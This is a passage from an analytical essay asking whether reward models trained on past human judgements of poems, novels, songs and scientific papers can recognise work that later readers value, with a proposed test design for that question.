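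Reviewed poems tended to use concrete language and to be rather bleak, with words such as "hollow" and "blank". Obscure poems used uplifting abstractions and the words "we" and "our" more often. The same list of words distinguished Byron from lesser-known poets in 1821 and T. S. Eliot's *Prufrock and Other Observations* from lesser-known work in 1917, although critics usually describe a revolution in poetry between those dates.

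The model also mistakenly gave later books higher probabilities of review, even though the reviewed and random volumes were similarly spread over time. A model trained on poetry from 1845 to 1869 rated poetry from the 1870s as more likely to be reviewed than the poetry it was trained on. Poetry in general was becoming darker and more concrete, qualities that magazines already favoured. Underwood and Sellers suggest that poets may have imitated and slightly exaggerated successful work, or that readers may have formed their standards by contrasting new poetry with old, but they don't claim to know which explanation is right.

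This is good evidence that a model of past taste can favour work that anticipates a trend. The old model would have overrated the poetry of the next decade. It also scored poems higher the darker and more concrete they were, without limit, so a generator trained to maximise its score would probably have produced poems bleaker than readers wanted.

The study is much weaker evidence about work that critics first rejected, because it counted a book as successful if a magazine reviewed it at the time, not decades later, even if the reviewer hated it. Some of the model's accuracy may also come from nationality. The library held more obscure American books than obscure British ones, and the model was right for 83.5% of American and Canadian writers but only 74.7% of British and Irish ones. Underwood and Sellers say that the model "isn't judging quality", and compare it to a literary agent who knows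 what kind of writing gets noticed.

### Looking like the future

Anticipating a trend accounts for only a small part of lasting success. Griebel, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Locating the Leading Edge of Cultural Change*, measured whether texts look as if someone wrote them later than they did:

precocity = difference from earlier texts − difference from later texts

The researchers applied this measure to 8,918 works of fiction from 1890 to 2000 and about 83,000 articles from literary studies and economics. Precocious texts tended to be more prominent and to have younger authors. But the best versions of the measure explained only 7 to 9% of the variation in prominence. The figure was about 7% for fiction, where the researchers compared 463 books that literary scholars had discussed with others that the scholars hadn't.

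The rest could reflect quality, prestige, promotion or luck. The measure uses texts from the 20 or so years after publication, so nobody could have used it to predict which books would succeed when they came out. It worked better when it was limited to the most precocious quarter of each text. A reward model that reacts mainly to the general character of a novel might therefore miss the few passages that matter most.

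Younger people's preferences may be an early sign of where taste is going. Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, studied 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. An author's year of birth explained 54.7% of the change over time better than the year of publication did. Writers seem to form many of their habits early and keep them. If readers do the same, developers could learn something about the taste of 2040 by asking which works today's 20-year-olds like and their parents don't. This wouldn't help them recognise a work that 20-year-olds also dislike.

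### Predicting which papers scientists will cite

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with scientific papers in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas that will have a long-term impact. They cite Hume's joint verdict of qualified judges and treat citations as the scientific community's verdict. From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, they made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had far more citations than the other. They then trained language models to predict the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts.

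On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, the best model was right 83.1% of the time, up from 71.7% before this training. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. Some of what the model learned from this training clearly held for newer papers too.

The papers from 2025 had been out for less than two years when Tong and colleagues tested the model. Their formal definition of impact adds up citations over all future years, but the test rewards picking topics that become popular quickly. A paper that nobody cites until 2045 would count as the wrong answer. The cutoff also restricts only when papers came out, not when they were cited. If the training data include citations made in 2025, the model has learned from the same scientific fashions that determined the correct answers.

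Hume's judges are supposed to be free from prejudice, but scientists often cite a paper because others have cited it or because its author is famous. Tong and colleagues use their model as a reward model to train a second model to propose research ideas. A laboratory that followed these proposals might do well by current standards, while ideas that the field doesn't yet value would receive low scores.

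Songs would be a useful comparison, because many hits disappear within a year and a few last for decades. The editorial *‘Evergreen’ songs as an experimental model for studying cultural evolution* predicts that lasting songs have measurable properties that equally successful short-term hits lack, even after allowing for marketing, early chart success and later media exposure. This is a research proposal, not yet a result. Later exposure will be hard to allow for, because radio stations replay popular songs and the replaying may itself make people like them. Developers of image-preference models could run a simpler test by training a model on one year's labels and checking how well it predicts new labellers' judgements of new images five years later.

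### How often recognition comes late

Neglected scientific papers also rarely become successful. Researchers call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it attracts little attention for years and then many citations. According to *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets*, Glänzel and Garfield found that 1.3 in every 10,000 papers were neglected at first and highly cited later.

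The number depends on the definition. Qing Ke and colleagues proposed a measure in 2015 that needs no fixed threshold, and the database *SciSciNet* gives it for 52.7 million articles. It draws a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year, then adds up how far the paper fell below the line:

B = Σ (line at year t − citations in year t) / max(1, citations in year t)

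The sum runs from the paper's first year to the year with the most citations. A paper with no citations for ten years and 20 in the next year has B = 90. A paper that rises steadily from 0 to 20 over the same time has B = 0. B puts papers on a continuous scale, and *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* also describes a range from mild to extreme cases. It reports that the chance of waking from a deep sleep falls steeply as the sleep gets longer.

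A paper can succeed late for reasons other than being ahead of its field. *Delayed Recognition* lists other proposed causes, including poor writing, too little promotion and an author with low standing. Fixing any of these might have made the paper successful at once. The counts of late successes also leave out good papers that nobody ever rediscovered.

This rarity makes late successes hard to pick out. Suppose a model could identify 80% of sleeping beauties on publication and wrongly flagged only 5% of other papers. Among 10,000 papers, it would flag about 500 ordinary ones and one sleeping beauty. A publisher or gallery could still use such a model to make a shorter list for experts to read. But a generator trained to produce what the model flags would mostly produce work that never finds an audience.

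### Must a reward model mark down the unfamiliar?

One argument is that a reward model will give unfamiliar work low scores if it accurately predicts people's first reactions. Reward models learn mainly from these reactions, people are often wary of what they don't know, and Zhang and colleagues found that labellers prefer typical text even when it is no more correct.

This argument is convincing when the labellers have seen the new style and disliked it. It is weaker when the data contain nothing like the new work, because the score then depends on how the model extrapolates. The score could be too low or, as with the poetry of the 1870s, too high. A high score in such a case is not good evidence that the model has recognised good work, since a model can also overrate nonsense.

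The main reply is that a model may learn general features that people go on valuing when fashions change. Suppose readers judge stories by how well they hold together, which they always value, and by how ornate the prose is, which happens to be in fashion:

R = construction + 0.8 · ornament

The model marks down the plain, unfashionable style, but a plain story can still outrank a conventional one if it is good enough. A conventional story with 1.5 for construction and 1 for ornament scores 2.3. A plain story with 3 for construction and −1 for ornament scores 2.2, so the model ranks it just below. With 3.5 for construction, the plain story would score 2.7 and rank higher.

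This works only if the model has learned the two weights separately. If nearly all the well-constructed stories in the data were also ornate, the labels couldn't show which quality readers liked, and the model might put most of the weight on ornament. Developers could reduce this problem with labels from several periods. If readers preferred ornate prose in one period and plain prose in another, but liked well-constructed stories in both, training would tend to put more weight on construction.

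Underwood and Sellers' results suggest that poetry has some features of this kind, since the same words predicted attention for most of a century. But a prejudice can last that long too. Their model gave lower scores to poems about homes, kindness and valour. Those poems may have been worse, or the editors of literary magazines may have looked down on popular sentiment throughout that period.

General features also help least with work that people have to learn to appreciate. If a composer invents a new way of organising sounds, no earlier listener could have shown a liking for it. Learning progress might help, since it can reveal a pattern in an unfamiliar piece even if nobody has liked that pattern before. But many learnable patterns are dull, so developers would still need to find out which ones people enjoy once they have learned them.

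### A fair test

A direct test would be to check whether a model can pick out works that critics rejected and later readers admired. For novels, researchers could train a reward model only on judgements made before a cutoff such as 1900, then collect novels from the following 20 years that publishers or reviewers at first rejected and that scholars were discussing widely 50 years later. Selecting the novels by a fixed rule, such as the number of scholarly articles about each one, would prevent the researchers from choosing examples that suit the model.

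Each of these novels should be paired with one that stayed rejected, from the same year and genre, with equally harsh early reviews and an author about as well known. Without these pairs, a model that gave high scores to everything strange would seem able to recognise work ahead of its time. The model would score both novels in each pair, and guessing would pick the one that was later accepted half the time. With 200 pairs, a result above about 57% would be hard to put down to chance.

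It is hard to keep later opinion out of the model. Most reward models start from a language model trained on a vast amount of text, which may include both a novel and a century of praise for it. Underwood points out that nobody outside the companies has a list of the books their commercial models were trained on. Researchers at Berkeley asked models to fill in missing names and found that GPT-4 had memorised many books in detail. It also estimated a book's publication date more accurately when it had memorised the book well.

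Removing the novels and their reviews from the training data would not be enough. Later writers imitated the successful novels, so a model trained on modern prose would rate a once-shocking style as ordinary. All of the model's training text, including the text used in pretraining, has to predate the cutoff. Underwood and Sellers' model mostly avoids this problem because it used word counts and had no pretraining, but word counts miss much of what makes a novel good. Researchers could also use a model to score newly rejected manuscripts today and keep the scores secret, but they might have to wait 50 years to learn whether the scores were right.

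A model might pass this test because it had learned to predict which books would get promoted. Researchers could check for this by adapting the design of the song experiment. They would give several separate groups of readers the same obscure books, promote different ones at random in each group, and have the readers read and discuss them for a year. If the model's choices gained admirers in most groups, including those where other books were promoted, promotion would be an unlikely explanation. If readers also rated those books higher on a second reading, but did not rate the matched books higher, the model would have found work that people learn to like.

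To look for quality that doesn't depend on reception, the researchers could ask experienced critics to judge the books without knowing who wrote them, their reputations or the model's scores. The critics would have to explain their verdicts so that others could check their reasons against the text. Agreement with the critics would count in the model's favour, but experienced judges can also fail to recognise work ahead of its time, as Gérôme did with the Impressionists.
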